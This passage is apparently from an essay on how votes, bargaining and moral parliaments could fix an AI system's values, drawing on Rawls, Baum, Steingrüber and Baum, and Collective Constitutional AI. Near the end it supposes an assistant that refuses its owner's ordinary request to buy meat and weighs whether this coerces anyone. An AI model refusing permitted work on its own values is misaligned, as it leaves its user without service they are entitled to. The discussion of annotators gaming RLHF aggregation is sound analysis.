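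In the three-theory example, each theory's top option gets 3 points, the compromise gets 1, and the other two options, which are tied, get −2 each. The weighted totals are 1 for the compromise, 0 for A, −0.25 for B and −0.75 for C. The compromise wins again, but it would also win if its score under every theory were 0.1 instead of 7, because the rankings would be the same. Delegates in a parliament would reject such a poor compromise and choose the lottery instead.

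In 2021 the machine-learning researchers Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman applied related ideas to agents that learn from rewards, using simple simulated trolley problems. One of their methods gave each theory a limited number of votes to use over a series of decisions, and another rescaled the theories' scores by their variance before combining them. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has since built an online tool in which users assign seats to moral outlooks and compare how different rules would divide a charitable budget. Other researchers have proposed using language models as delegates. These models could produce the arguments and offers that Newberry and Ord leave readers to imagine, though they might also misinterpret a theory or negotiate badly for it.

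### Is there a standard the parliament is sure to meet?

Newberry and Ord define an option as appropriate if the decision-maker's moral parliament endorses it. That definition can't serve as an independent criterion for judging the parliament, because it refers to the parliament itself.

The parliament is an imperfect procedure relative to the independent criterion of maximal expected choiceworthiness, because it can fail to meet it, as it did when the first theory's scores were ten times larger. Someone who knows the credences and comparable scores can also calculate the best option directly, without delegates. Newberry and Ord answer that imagining a parliament may be easier than estimating scores, and may in practice bring people closer to the ideal choice even if expected choiceworthiness defines it. That is possible, but they don't test it. If the theories' scores aren't comparable,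 there is no maximum expected choiceworthiness for the parliament to approximate.

One could instead require the parliament to choose the option that the true moral theory ranks highest. In the three-theory example, the parliament is certain to fail this test if one of the theories is true, because none of them ranks the compromise first. However, choosing a known second-best can be sensible. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case in which 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts and a flood is coming. Blocking the shaft they are in saves them all, blocking the other drowns them all, and blocking neither saves 90. Someone with no idea which shaft the miners are in should block neither, even though blocking the correct one would save more.

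A weaker criterion requires each theory's expected score to be at least its credence times its best available score, like a proportional share among people. A real lottery with binding deals meets it, since delegates accept a deal only if they expect to gain. Newberry and Ord's version can violate it. If we remove the compromise from the example, A wins outright and the second theory gets 0 instead of 3.5.

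### Credences and the splitting of theories

The parliament takes credences as given, and small changes in them can change the winner. Without the compromise, A beats B by 40% to 35%, but moving three percentage points from the first theory to the second makes B the winner by 38% to 37%. When a person is deciding what to eat, the relevant credences are their own. An AI system's values could reflect the credences of its developer, a panel of philosophers or the public, and the procedure doesn't determine whose to use.

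Someone also has to decide what counts as one theory. Following the most likely theory works badly when similar theories are counted separately. If a person has 10% credence in egoism and 90% in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, each version gets only 9%, so the person would have to follow egoism. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids this because delegates vote individually, so it makes no difference whether 90 of them belong to one party or to ten parties with the same preferences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula is also unaffected, because splitting a theory into identical copies divides its exponent among them without changing the product.

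Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's original formula, without the exponents, and consider the difference unimportant for their purposes. But the difference matters when a theory is split into copies. Suppose two equally credible theories can share 12 units of gain. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 6. If we split the first theory into two identical copies, its gain appears twice in the product, which is then largest when the first theory gets 8 and the second gets 4.

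The parliament has trouble when the versions of a theory differ slightly. Suppose there is no compromise, and the first theory splits into two versions, each with a credence of 0.20. Each gives its own variant of A a score of 10 and the other's variant 9.9. The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so both versions expect 3.98 if they vote separately. If they unite behind one variant, the version that prefers it expects 4 but the other expects only 3.96, so they don't unite. B then wins with 35% of the votes, and both versions get 0. The delegates' false belief, which encourages compromise in other cases, prevents it here, because they would have had every reason to unite if they had known that the option with the most votes would win.

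### One agent's doubts and other people's disagreements

So far, the parliament has represented one agent's moral uncertainty. In *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) contrast theories of what individuals should do when they are unsure about morality with public reason liberalism, a tradition in political philosophy about how societies should decide when their members disagree. A developer choosing values for a widely used chatbot faces both problems.

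Credence in a moral view can differ from popular support for it. If 40% of stakeholders think a chatbot must refuse demeaning jokes, a developer might be 95% confident that they are right, or only 5%. A parliament that allocates seats by credence could therefore give almost no influence to a view that millions of people hold. Allocating seats by support would make the parliament a form of proportional representation, with moral theories in place of parties.

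Combining the two also requires choosing which comes first. Suppose two stakeholders each have 60% credence in a theory that favours specification X and 40% in one that favours Y, while a third stakeholder is certain of the theory that favours Y. If each stakeholder holds a private parliament and they then vote, X wins by two to one. If the developer averages all three stakeholders' credences and holds one parliament, the theory that favours Y has 60% of the seats and Y wins.

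Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that collecting people's views can't replace moral reasoning of this kind. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and these are moral decisions. Their example is a system deciding whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. It has to weigh the girl's dignity against the photograph's historical importance, even if people agree on the answer.

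Giving seats to theories instead of people also allows a moral parliament to do things that real stakeholders could object to. Nobody is wronged when utilitarianism loses a vote or when imaginary delegates are misled about the voting rule. But if a developer told real stakeholders that each option's chance of being adopted would match its share of the votes, and then always adopted the option with the most votes, they would have bargained under false pretences.

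## What every procedure takes as given: participants, options and honest reports

Unlike people who share a cake, the stakeholders in an AI system start without a settled list of participants, agreed claims or fixed options. Someone has to list the participants, decide how much each one counts, supply the options and find out what people want. Stakeholders can dispute all of these decisions, each of which can change the result even if the rule for combining views stays the same.

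### Who takes part and how much they count

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) sorts a designer's decisions into three kinds: whose views the AI system includes (*standing*), how it identifies those views (*measurement*), and how it combines them (*aggregation*). He argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the system, because the decisions determine how it would work out what people want.

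Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users whether a chatbot should write demeaning jokes about private people, and 60% say yes. The developer then asks 1,000 people who don't use the chatbot but might be the target of a joke, and 30% say yes. Support across the two groups is 45%, so the result under majority rule changes to refusal, although nobody has changed their mind.

Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They may want to arrive quickly, while everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how engineers programmed such cars. Across a worldwide fleet, learning only from occupants could do a lot of environmental damage.

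Many of those affected can't vote or answer a survey. Elections exclude children, and about a quarter of the world's population was under 15 when Baum wrote. Future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, don't exist yet, and animals can't fill in a questionnaire. Someone could speak for future people or for animals, but the designer would have to choose that person. Baum warns that if robots that manage livestock learn their values only from humans, they could continue the abuse of animals on factory farms.

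A designer may also want to exclude some people, such as those with violent or sadistic values. The designer must then define who they are, and Baum points out that ideas about madness and mental illness have changed dramatically.

Giving all participants equal weight is another decision that needs a defence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it, so the most persistent users had the most influence, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. Baum thinks one vote per person might have worked better. But if AI systems ever had standing and got one vote each, someone could copy them until they outvoted everyone else. If animals got less weight than humans because they are less cognitively sophisticated, the same argument would give humans less weight than a more sophisticated AI system.

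### What counts as a person's view

People's answers depend on how the question is asked. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present, which found annual discount rates from −6% to infinity. Much of that variation seems to come from differences in the studies' methods. At −6%, a harm in 30 years counts about 6.4 times as much as the same harm today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. A designer could pick a study from either end of this range and claim to be following human values.

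What people do can also conflict with what they say. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car trained on her driving will learn to speed, while one trained on her views about how people should drive will learn to save energy. A chatbot developer faces the same choice if users pick flattering responses in comparisons but say in surveys that they want honest ones. RLHF would train the chatbot on their picks, while a constitution based on the survey would require honesty.

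Some researchers would avoid these conflicts by measuring what people would want if they had thought carefully about their values. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which a very advanced AI system would work this out for humanity. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. The designer would also have to decide whether people should reflect alone or in groups, and for how long.

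### Why collecting views doesn't avoid moral judgment

Baum considers three reasons for basing an AI system on society's values. The first is fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them. He finds this sentiment admirable but thinks it gives designers little guidance on who should have a say and how. The second is that designers can avoid making ethical decisions themselves, which he rejects because they still have to decide on standing, measurement and aggregation. The third is that crowds make better decisions than individuals. This needs a standard for "better", and using the crowd's own view as that standard would be circular.

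Kevin Baum and Slavkovik also think collecting people's views only moves moral judgment elsewhere. As an example, they compare the reasons for and against a website removing the photograph of a girl fleeing a napalm attack.

| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | favourable | neutral | unfavourable |
| Keep it | unfavourable | favourable | favourable |

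Keeping the photograph has two favourable marks and removing it has one. A rule that requires at least two favourable marks permits only keeping it, while a rule that rejects any option with an unfavourable mark permits neither.

Even with a survey, someone would still have to choose how to combine the considerations. Suppose a website should remove the photograph only if it seriously violates the girl's dignity and its historical importance doesn't justify showing it. Three people answer as follows.

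| | Does it seriously violate her dignity? | Is the historical justification too weak? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |

A majority answers yes to each of the first two questions, which implies the website should remove the photograph. But a majority also says the website should keep it. Whether the photograph stays therefore depends on whether the designer chooses to ask people for their reasons or their conclusions.

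*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* divides such decisions into five parts (COMAL): criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. Origin and measurement correspond roughly to Baum's first two headings. Criteria concerns what counts as a value, for example whether developers should look for helpfulness and harmlessness or something else. Legitimacy concerns what entitles anyone to make the other decisions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, similarly separates choosing values from deciding who has the authority to choose them. She argues that there is no single correct way to include many values, and that insisting on one would contradict pluralism.

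### The regress argument

If a developer shouldn't impose these decisions, the obvious alternative is to let stakeholders make them. But the stakeholders need a procedure for doing so, and that procedure raises the same problem. The argument has four premises:

1. The outcome of a procedure depends on its settings, which include who takes part, what they can choose, how someone measures their views and which rule combines them.
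2. Stakeholders disagree about the settings.
3. When a disputed setting affects the outcome, the outcome is fair only if the stakeholders chose that setting by a fair procedure.
4. Any procedure for choosing settings has settings of its own, and stakeholders disagree about those too.

If all four are true, every fair procedure requires an earlier fair procedure, so there can be no first one and no outcome can be fair. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum accepts a version of this reasoning and notes that the political scientist Mahendra Prasad calls the difficulty the "democratic imposition problem".

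The third premise is open to doubt. In many countries, only men could vote on whether to let women vote. That procedure was unfair, but giving women the vote was right for reasons that didn't depend on the result of any ballot. A developer could likewise argue directly that the targets of demeaning jokes should have a say. This stops the regress, but it relies on a moral standard from outside the procedure, and others may dispute that standard.

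The fourth premise may also be too strong, because people who disagree about a great deal can still agree on minimal conditions. They might agree that everyone should count equally and that a response should never win if everyone prefers another one. These conditions exclude dictatorship and the rule that picks the alphabetically first response, but they allow both the Borda rule and the Copeland rule. People don't have to choose between those two rules when both pick the same winner. For example, if four annotators rank three responses A, B, C and a fifth ranks them B, C, A, then A wins under both.

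Agreement on minimal conditions did not settle which rule the five annotators in the section on voting should use. Three of them ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, so the Copeland rule picked A and the Borda rule picked B. If they know this when they vote on which rule to use, the three will choose Copeland and the two will choose Borda. Copeland wins under either rule, because the two rules agree when there are only two options. This ends the regress of choosing a rule for choosing a rule, but the vote on the rules only repeats the vote on the responses. The annotators would have more reason to judge the rules on their merits if they chose one before knowing which response it would favour.

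Baum and Slavkovik think that where people don't agree on moral principles, the best we can do is to make a procedure's assumptions explicit, let people scrutinise them and remain willing to revise them. Women's suffrage shows that a procedure with unfair settings can correct itself. But this approach has limits, since women depended on the men who already had the vote, and future people can't campaign for inclusion at all.

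### Who writes the options

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as a roughly representative sample of the US public. They used Polis, a website where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 votes each, so a typical participant voted on only a small share of the others' statements.

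This process gave participants more control over the options than a survey with fixed answers. But the organisers wrote the first statements as examples, and they removed submissions that they considered hateful, irrelevant, nonsensical or technically infeasible. They also decided how to measure consensus. Polis sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns (two in this case) and scores each statement roughly by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it.

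This score can rank a less popular statement above a more popular one. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%.

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All participants | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Statement 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

Like the Nash product, the score favours options that leave no party far behind. It protects the small group from statements that most of its members reject. It also tends to exclude the most divisive statements from the constitution, so the trained model gets no direct instruction on the questions where the groups disagree most.

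The organisers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two responses. Merging changes how much influence an idea has, because this kind of training picks a principle at random for each comparison. If three out of ten principles are about honesty, honesty guides 30% of the comparisons. Merging those three into one leaves eight principles, so honesty guides 12.5%. This stops people from gaining influence by submitting the same idea many times, but someone has to judge which ideas are the same, as with near-duplicate responses in reward training.

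The public's finished constitution shared about half its concepts and values with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a stereotype test covering nine social dimensions, including disability and physical appearance.

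This is encouraging, but the comparison can't separate the public's contribution from the organisers' editing. Researchers also chose the nine dimensions in advance, which don't include caste, for example. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls this kind of problem "ontological flattening", in which designers turn contested meanings into a fixed technical category that is hard to challenge. It argues that a system can produce varied answers while the people it affects have no authority over the categories, the evaluation or the rule for combining views.

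### How much developers let the public decide

Ovadya and colleagues report that most leading AI companies have experimented with public input. Besides Anthropic's exercise, they mention Meta's Community Forums, Google DeepMind's STELA project and an OpenAI programme of grants for democratic input. They propose a scale for how much power a company gives up:

| Level | What the democratic process does |
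|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the company's decision |
| 2 | Writes rules that the company adopts unless it uses a set procedure to amend or veto them |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when certain conditions arise |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes |

By these definitions, Collective Constitutional AI was at level 1. Anthropic used the full public constitution only for a research model, though Ovadya and colleagues note that the company used one clause to train a model it released.

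OpenAI's 2025 survey about its Model Spec was also at level 1. Participants could influence the rules but had no power to change them. The company turned recurring disagreements into proposed changes, then decided for itself which to adopt, postpone or reject.

A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to the result can be risky if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if the process is easy to manipulate. Level 5 comes closest to answering the regress argument, because participants could revise the procedure itself, but someone still has to choose the first participants and rules.

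### When voters have a reason to lie

In divide-and-choose, a cutter who doesn't know the chooser's tastes has a selfish reason to cut the cake evenly. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that voting rules can't generally rely on self-interest in this way. Their theorem concerns any rule f that takes a profile P of strict rankings and picks one winner without using chance. People may submit any ranking, and at least three options can win. The rule is strategyproof if, for every profile P, every person i and every false ranking Q that i could submit,

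person i does not prefer f(Q, P₋ᵢ) to f(P),

where P₋ᵢ is everyone else's rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one particular person always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

The example of the five annotators shows how voters can gain by lying. Under the Borda rule, honest rankings give B 7 points, A 6 and C 2. Three annotators honestly rank the options A, B, C. If two of them report A, C, B instead, B falls to 5 points, C rises to 4 and A wins with 6. The two annotators who honestly ranked B first now get A, their last choice. Honest voters have no guarantee like the one in divide-and-choose, where an honest person always gets at least half the cake.

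Lying can also backfire. Suppose all three of A's supporters report A, C, B. If the other two annotators stay honest, A wins. But if those two anticipate the lie, they can report C, B, A. C then wins with 7 points to A's 6, and they prefer C to A. But all five annotators prefer B to C, and B would have won if everyone had been honest.

The theorem shows that some profiles reward lying, but not how often annotators will face such profiles or recognise them. A paid annotator who sees a few comparisons and knows nothing about the other answers may have little opportunity to lie to their advantage. An organised group that wants to change how a popular chatbot treats a political issue has more opportunity and a stronger motive.

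Majority rule is strategyproof when there are only two options. With more options, a procedure can be strategyproof if it uses chance, as random dictatorship does, or if people's preferences are restricted to certain kinds. As an example of restricted preferences, suppose a reward model needs a weight for politeness, and three annotators' ideal weights are 1, 2 and 6. Each wants the final weight to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If the developer averages honest reports, the weight is 3, but the third annotator can raise it to 6 by reporting 15. If the developer uses the median, the weight is 2, and the third annotator can't raise it by exaggerating.

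Thomas Kleine Buening and others applied this idea to RLHF. They proved that a single annotator who lies strategically can make existing methods perform arbitrarily badly for the group. They also proved that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method with k annotators achieves only 1/k of the best possible total welfare. Their alternative, the *Median-of-MLEs*, finds the weights that best explain each annotator's comparisons (the maximum-likelihood estimate, or MLE) and takes the median for each feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe it as approximately strategyproof. The median limits how far one annotator can move the result, but it also reduces the influence of honest people with unusually strong views, such as an annotator whose ideal weight really is 6.

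According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, strategyproof methods in their setting in effect offer each person a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on what the others report, then give them their favourite item on it. The chooser in divide-and-choose is in this position because the cutter has already fixed the two pieces. The median works similarly. When the other two annotators report 1 and 2, the third can obtain any weight between 1 and 2, and 2 is the closest to their preferred 6.

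With a shared specification, though, everyone receives the same one, so it must be each person's favourite on their own menu. This severely limits what the menus can contain. If two people could each choose from every possible specification and had different favourites, no single specification could be the favourite of both.

### Changing people's values before the count

A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to misreport preferences, but it can't stop anyone from changing people's preferences or removing the people who hold them. Baum's 2024 paper uses "manipulation" to mean any action that changes a society's combined values in a direction the manipulator prefers. The table sorts his examples by whether the manipulation changes the system's design or happens while the system is in use.

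| | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Draw voting districts to favour one side | None given |

His most extreme case involves two countries. One builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of everyone alive, and the other uses its army to kill the first country's population. The system then follows the attackers' values, as designed. This is speculative, but Baum argues that past killing already affects whose values count. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas without the genocide, and he notes that they tend to place more value on nature and future generations. A survey of everyone now alive in the Americas could be perfectly representative and still reflect the result of that violence.

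Some attempts to change people's values, such as ethics education and honest public debate, seem fair to most people. A developer therefore needs a way to tell good influence from bad, and Baum suggests three tests. A manipulation may be bad because an existing democratic process forbids it, because it worsens the system's standing (whose values count), measurement or aggregation, or because it is wrong under an ethical theory that doesn't depend on people's combined values.

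Killing opponents can pass the second test if the system gives standing only to living people. It can also pass the first test in a dictatorship, where no democratic process has outlawed the killing. It would then fail only the third test. Baum concludes that designers need a standard that doesn't come from society's combined values, because whatever they decide about manipulation helps to determine those values. One of his suggestions is a system that mainly maximises total welfare and follows the public's values only where this doesn't significantly reduce welfare. The designer would then have to choose a measure of welfare, and the public could not overrule that choice by voting.

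## What the procedures can claim if they are not perfect

If a vote or bargain isn't a perfect procedure for choosing an AI system's values, it may still be an imperfect one, like a trial, or a pure one, like a series of fair bets. A developer could defend the result of a vote on either ground, but the two defences require different things of the vote.

### A just constitution can produce unjust laws

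Rawls applied his own categories to politics and concluded that even the best constitution is an imperfect procedure. He judged laws by two principles. The first is that everyone should have the same basic liberties. The second is that inequalities of wealth and power are acceptable only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions and the worst-off people benefit. No set of political rules can guarantee laws that meet both principles.

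A constitution must therefore pass two tests. First, it must itself respect people's equal liberties, including freedom of thought and equal political rights, so a dictatorship would fail even if the dictator made only just laws. Second, among the constitutions that respect these liberties, the best is the one most likely to lead to just laws. A democracy that regularly voted to persecute a minority would do badly on this test.

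Rawls defended majority rule as the best available way to get just laws, and rejected the idea that whatever the majority wants is right. He held that people who lose a vote must normally obey the resulting law, but they don't have to believe it is just.

Rawls contrasted an ideal market with an ideal legislature. In a perfectly competitive market, people who care only about themselves reach an efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The market is a perfect procedure for efficiency, much as divide-and-choose is for proportional shares. An ideal legislature is an imperfect procedure for justice, because its members can be mistaken even if they are all impartial and vote for what they think is just. Rawls knew of no way to design a constitution so that self-interested voters would produce just laws. A voting rule that turned stakeholders' selfish rankings into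 a fair value specification would be the same kind of design.

Markets also respond to how much people want things, since people spend more on what they want most. Rawls thought votes on questions of justice should ignore intensity, because people who are more confident in their opinions aren't more likely to be right. On this view, the Borda rule and Nash bargaining may be suitable for choosing a chatbot's tone but not for deciding whether it may mock a private person, because both respond to intensity.

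He also didn't rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, because legislators who debate don't vote independently. He still expected discussion to improve their decisions, since each knows things the others don't. When annotators compare responses alone, their mistakes may be more independent, but they can't learn from one another.

### Criticising and comparing imperfect procedures

If the procedure for choosing an AI system's values is imperfect, someone can accept that a vote was fair and still argue that the result is unjust. Suppose 60% of stakeholders vote to let a chatbot write demeaning jokes about private people. A person targeted by one of these jokes can complain without claiming the vote was rigged, and showing that the vote was fair doesn't answer the complaint.

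Rawls thought that people have a duty to comply with some unjust laws for the sake of a constitution that is just overall, as long as the injustice falls roughly evenly on different groups over time, isn't too severe in any particular case, and doesn't require anyone to accept the loss of basic liberties. He doubted that this duty extends to minorities that have suffered injustice for many years. The duty belongs to citizens of a nearly just society, so a company that holds a vote among its users has a weaker case for asking the losing side to accept the result than a legislature does.

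We should compare imperfect procedures by who their failures harm as well as by how often they fail. Suppose one procedure reaches a fair result in 95 of 100 decisions and another in 90. If the first procedure's five failures all harm the same small group, while the second's ten are spread across many groups, the second may be fairer.

Measuring success is difficult too, because it requires cases in which we know the right answer. Courts sometimes learn from new evidence that they convicted an innocent person, but a developer has no equivalent evidence for disputed questions. It could test a procedure on requests where almost everyone agrees about the best response, but a procedure that handles those well may do badly when people disagree. It can also look for known causes of error, such as loaded questions and missing participants.

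### Reasons for giving the public a say

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, place AI under imperfect procedural justice. They rule out perfect procedural justice because AI systems don't guarantee correct or just outcomes, and pure procedural justice because there are standards for correct outcomes.

Both reasons fit a government's fraud-detection system. A person either committed fraud or didn't, and the system will sometimes get it wrong. But an AI system's errors are different from errors in choosing its values, because stakeholders could choose values by a perfect procedure and still get a system that applies them badly. The second reason is also less convincing for a chatbot's behaviour on contested subjects, where people disagree about what the standard is and whether there is one. Wielinga and Buijsman mention possible goals such as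 improving lives, avoiding discrimination and maximising profit. These can conflict, so they don't form a usable criterion until someone decides how to trade them off.

Wielinga and Buijsman defend democracy both for its outcomes and for how a democratic procedure treats people. If public participation were valuable only for its results, a panel of experts with a better record should replace the public. They argue that those affected by an AI system should have a chance to be heard, and that the people in charge should consider their needs and show that they are doing so.

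Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. This suggests that people value having a say even when they don't change anything. But Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge another explanation, that people who tried the alternatives may have realised the original division was already the best.

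The experiment also measured whether people thought the procedure was fair, and people can be wrong about that. A company could make users feel heard and then ignore them. Wielinga and Buijsman rule this out by requiring decision-makers to take what people say seriously. They also require outcomes that reflect good relations between people, so their view isn't purely procedural. It is closer to Rawls's account of a constitution, which must be fair in itself and likely to produce good results. He too thought that equal political rights both improve the laws and support citizens' sense of their own worth.

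### The case for a fair process alone

Moral disagreement may be so deep that a fair process is all people can share. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, and also about whether moral questions have right answers, whether each has only one, and how anyone could find it. If a developer could prove that its chatbot's values were correct, the proof would help to justify imposing them on people who object. Without a proof, the developer lacks part of that justification, and advocates of democracy hope to supply it by giving everyone affected a say.

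This shows that we don't know the standard, not that there isn't one. A jury's uncertainty about whether the defendant is guilty doesn't make a trial a pure procedure. Someone who favours a pure procedure can reply that a standard can't help settle a dispute if nobody can show others what it requires. That is a good reply when the dispute is about how often a chatbot should use emojis, but a poor one if a majority votes for a chatbot that helps a government track down its critics. Many people are more certain that this would be wrong than they are about the fairness of any voting rule.

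A developer might defend a vote by claiming that the majority will probably find the right answer if there is one, and that the vote is fair even if there isn't. Steingrüber and Baum warn that the jury theorem assumes there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts that motivated the vote. They add that the theorem could also apply to a vote among experts. The developer's two claims are still consistent, because each covers a different possibility. However, the first may call for giving well-informed people more weight, and the second for giving everyone the same weight.

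Gabriel and Keeling (2025), whom Steingrüber and Baum quote, treat alignment as a matter of dealing fairly with people's claims. They worry that aligning AI with one moral scheme could lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". This worry might remain even if a developer discovered the true moral theory, since reasonable people could still reject it. The developer could instead look for principles that people with different values can accept as fair. These might be ones that many traditions already support for their own reasons, such as basic human rights, or ones that people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or social position. But broad agreement can hide disputes. For example, people may all want AI to be "just" and still disagree about whether justice concerns only how AI treats them or also who profits from it.

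Steingrüber and Baum ask when an AI system's values coerce anyone. Suppose an assistant refuses to buy meat. If its owner can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket's decision to sell only vegan food. It becomes coercive if people can hardly shop without that assistant. So experts might be able to choose a system's values without coercing anyone, as long as people can choose between systems. That choice answers the users' complaint, but not the complaint of people who are mocked by other users' chatbots.

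Stakeholders must also really control the procedure. Steingrüber and Baum report that Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that RLHF, written constitutions and the collection of many people's moral judgments all fail to be democratic. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a model, and that either experts or the public could choose the values. The criticism still applies to RLHF, because the training method also affects how annotators' conflicting answers combine. If an engineer alone chooses the method, the public hasn't fully decided the result, even if it supplied the data.

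### Predicted votes and simulated stakeholders

Rawls held that a pure procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry out the procedure. This is a problem for a developer who wants a language model to predict how people would vote instead of asking them, which could be much cheaper.

A perfect procedure doesn't have this problem. Suppose a computer knows exactly how A and B value every part of the earlier iced cake, and gives them the same pieces as an honest round of divide-and-choose. Each has at least half the cake by their own valuation, though neither took part in dividing it. The division would be just as fair if the computer had made it by accident. The criterion applies to the pieces, and divide-and-choose is only a reliable way of producing pieces that meet it. If the computer misjudged A's tastes and gave A a piece worth too little, A could tell.

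With a pure procedure, we only need to check whether people followed it properly. Suppose a developer predicts that 60% of stakeholders would vote to allow the demeaning jokes, and trains the chatbot to write them. The other 40% can object that no vote was held.

One can fairly ask what a vote would add if the prediction were certain to be right. Rawls's argument about bets doesn't fully answer this, because it concerns only what fair bets *could* have led to, while a prediction is a stronger claim about how the vote *would* have gone.

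There are two reasons to hold a vote rather than predict its result. First, there is often no fixed result to predict, because people argue, learn things and change their minds before they vote, and different debates could lead to different majorities. Second, people have a right to make the decision themselves, and predicting their choice doesn't satisfy that right. If you take a friend's car because you know she would have lent it to you, you have still taken it without her permission. *Justice After Identity* argues that, for the same reason, a government can't meet a duty to consult a community by asking a language model what its members would say.

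If the vote is an imperfect procedure, simulated stakeholders can provide evidence about the right outcome, and the main concern is their accuracy. *Justice After Identity* distinguishes three levels of simulation: copying a group's vocabulary, matching its average survey answers, and reproducing how its members weigh conflicting considerations and disagree with one another. Only the third is a serious simulation of the group's moral reasoning.

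Even an accurate simulation can pick the wrong winner. Suppose 52% of people support a proposal, and a simulation identifies every opponent correctly but mistakes one in ten supporters for opponents. It is right about almost 95% of people, yet it predicts only 46.8% support, so the proposal fails.

Simulations can still help prepare a real vote. A developer could use them to find objections the organisers missed, then let the people whose views were simulated correct those objections.

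### Imagined parliaments

Nobody can carry out a moral parliament in Rawls's sense, because its delegates are imaginary. This doesn't matter when one person uses it to think through their own moral doubts, since the decision is theirs. But if a developer uses it to settle a dispute among millions of stakeholders, the imaginary votes can't make the result fair to those stakeholders as real votes might.

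Rawls used imaginary procedures too, which may seem to break his own rule. He argued for his two principles by asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or beliefs. He also called a law sufficiently just if we can conclude that most members of an ideal legislature would vote for it. These legislators are impartial and try to follow the two principles.

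The ideal legislature gives people a standard for judging real laws, but it doesn't replace the real legislature. A developer can likewise use an imagined parliament to argue that some value specification is just. If real stakeholders then voted for something else, their vote would be an imperfect procedure by that standard.

The result of an imaginary procedure also depends on what we assume about the participants. *Justice After Identity* gives the example of the economist John Harsanyi, who, like Rawls, imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. Harsanyi assumed that they had an equal chance of being anyone and wanted the highest expected utility. Under those assumptions, they would choose utilitarianism, which Rawls rejected.

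### Fair conditions for a vote

A real vote also needs fair conditions. For majority rule, Rawls required freedom of speech and assembly, a fair chance for everyone to propose alternatives, and measures to stop wealthy people from controlling the debate.

Suppose a developer asks people in a country that jails critics of its government whether a chatbot should criticise the government, and 90% say no. Giving everyone one vote and counting honestly can't make that result fair, because people may have been afraid to say yes and may never have heard the arguments for allowing criticism. A company can cause a milder version of the same problem if it pays to promote the option it prefers or lets no one else write the options.

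No society meets these conditions completely, but fair votes may still be possible. Rawls assumed only a nearly just society when he discussed the duty to obey unjust laws. A developer can also fix some defects itself by keeping answers secret, paying people for their time, showing them arguments on several sides and letting them add options.

But the developer can't decide which defects matter without some idea of what fair conditions are. People who turn to a pure procedure because they can't agree on fair outcomes must still agree on fair conditions. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem, and it leads to the regress described in the previous section.

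### Rights first, then a vote

A developer could also fix some things in advance and let a vote decide the rest. Rawls called this arrangement *quasi-pure procedural justice*. His principles rule out some laws but don't pick one from those that remain. For example, they exclude extreme rates of saving for future generations but allow many rates in between. A law is just if it falls within the permitted range and a legislature with the authority to pass it has done so.

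To apply this to AI, let R be the set of value specifications that respect everyone's rights. A specification is fair if it belongs to R and stakeholders chose it in a fair vote that took place. The developer can guarantee that the winner belongs to R by keeping everything else off the ballot. Every voting rule is then a perfect procedure for staying within R, even one that picks the alphabetically first option. This does not guarantee that the trained model will follow the specification.

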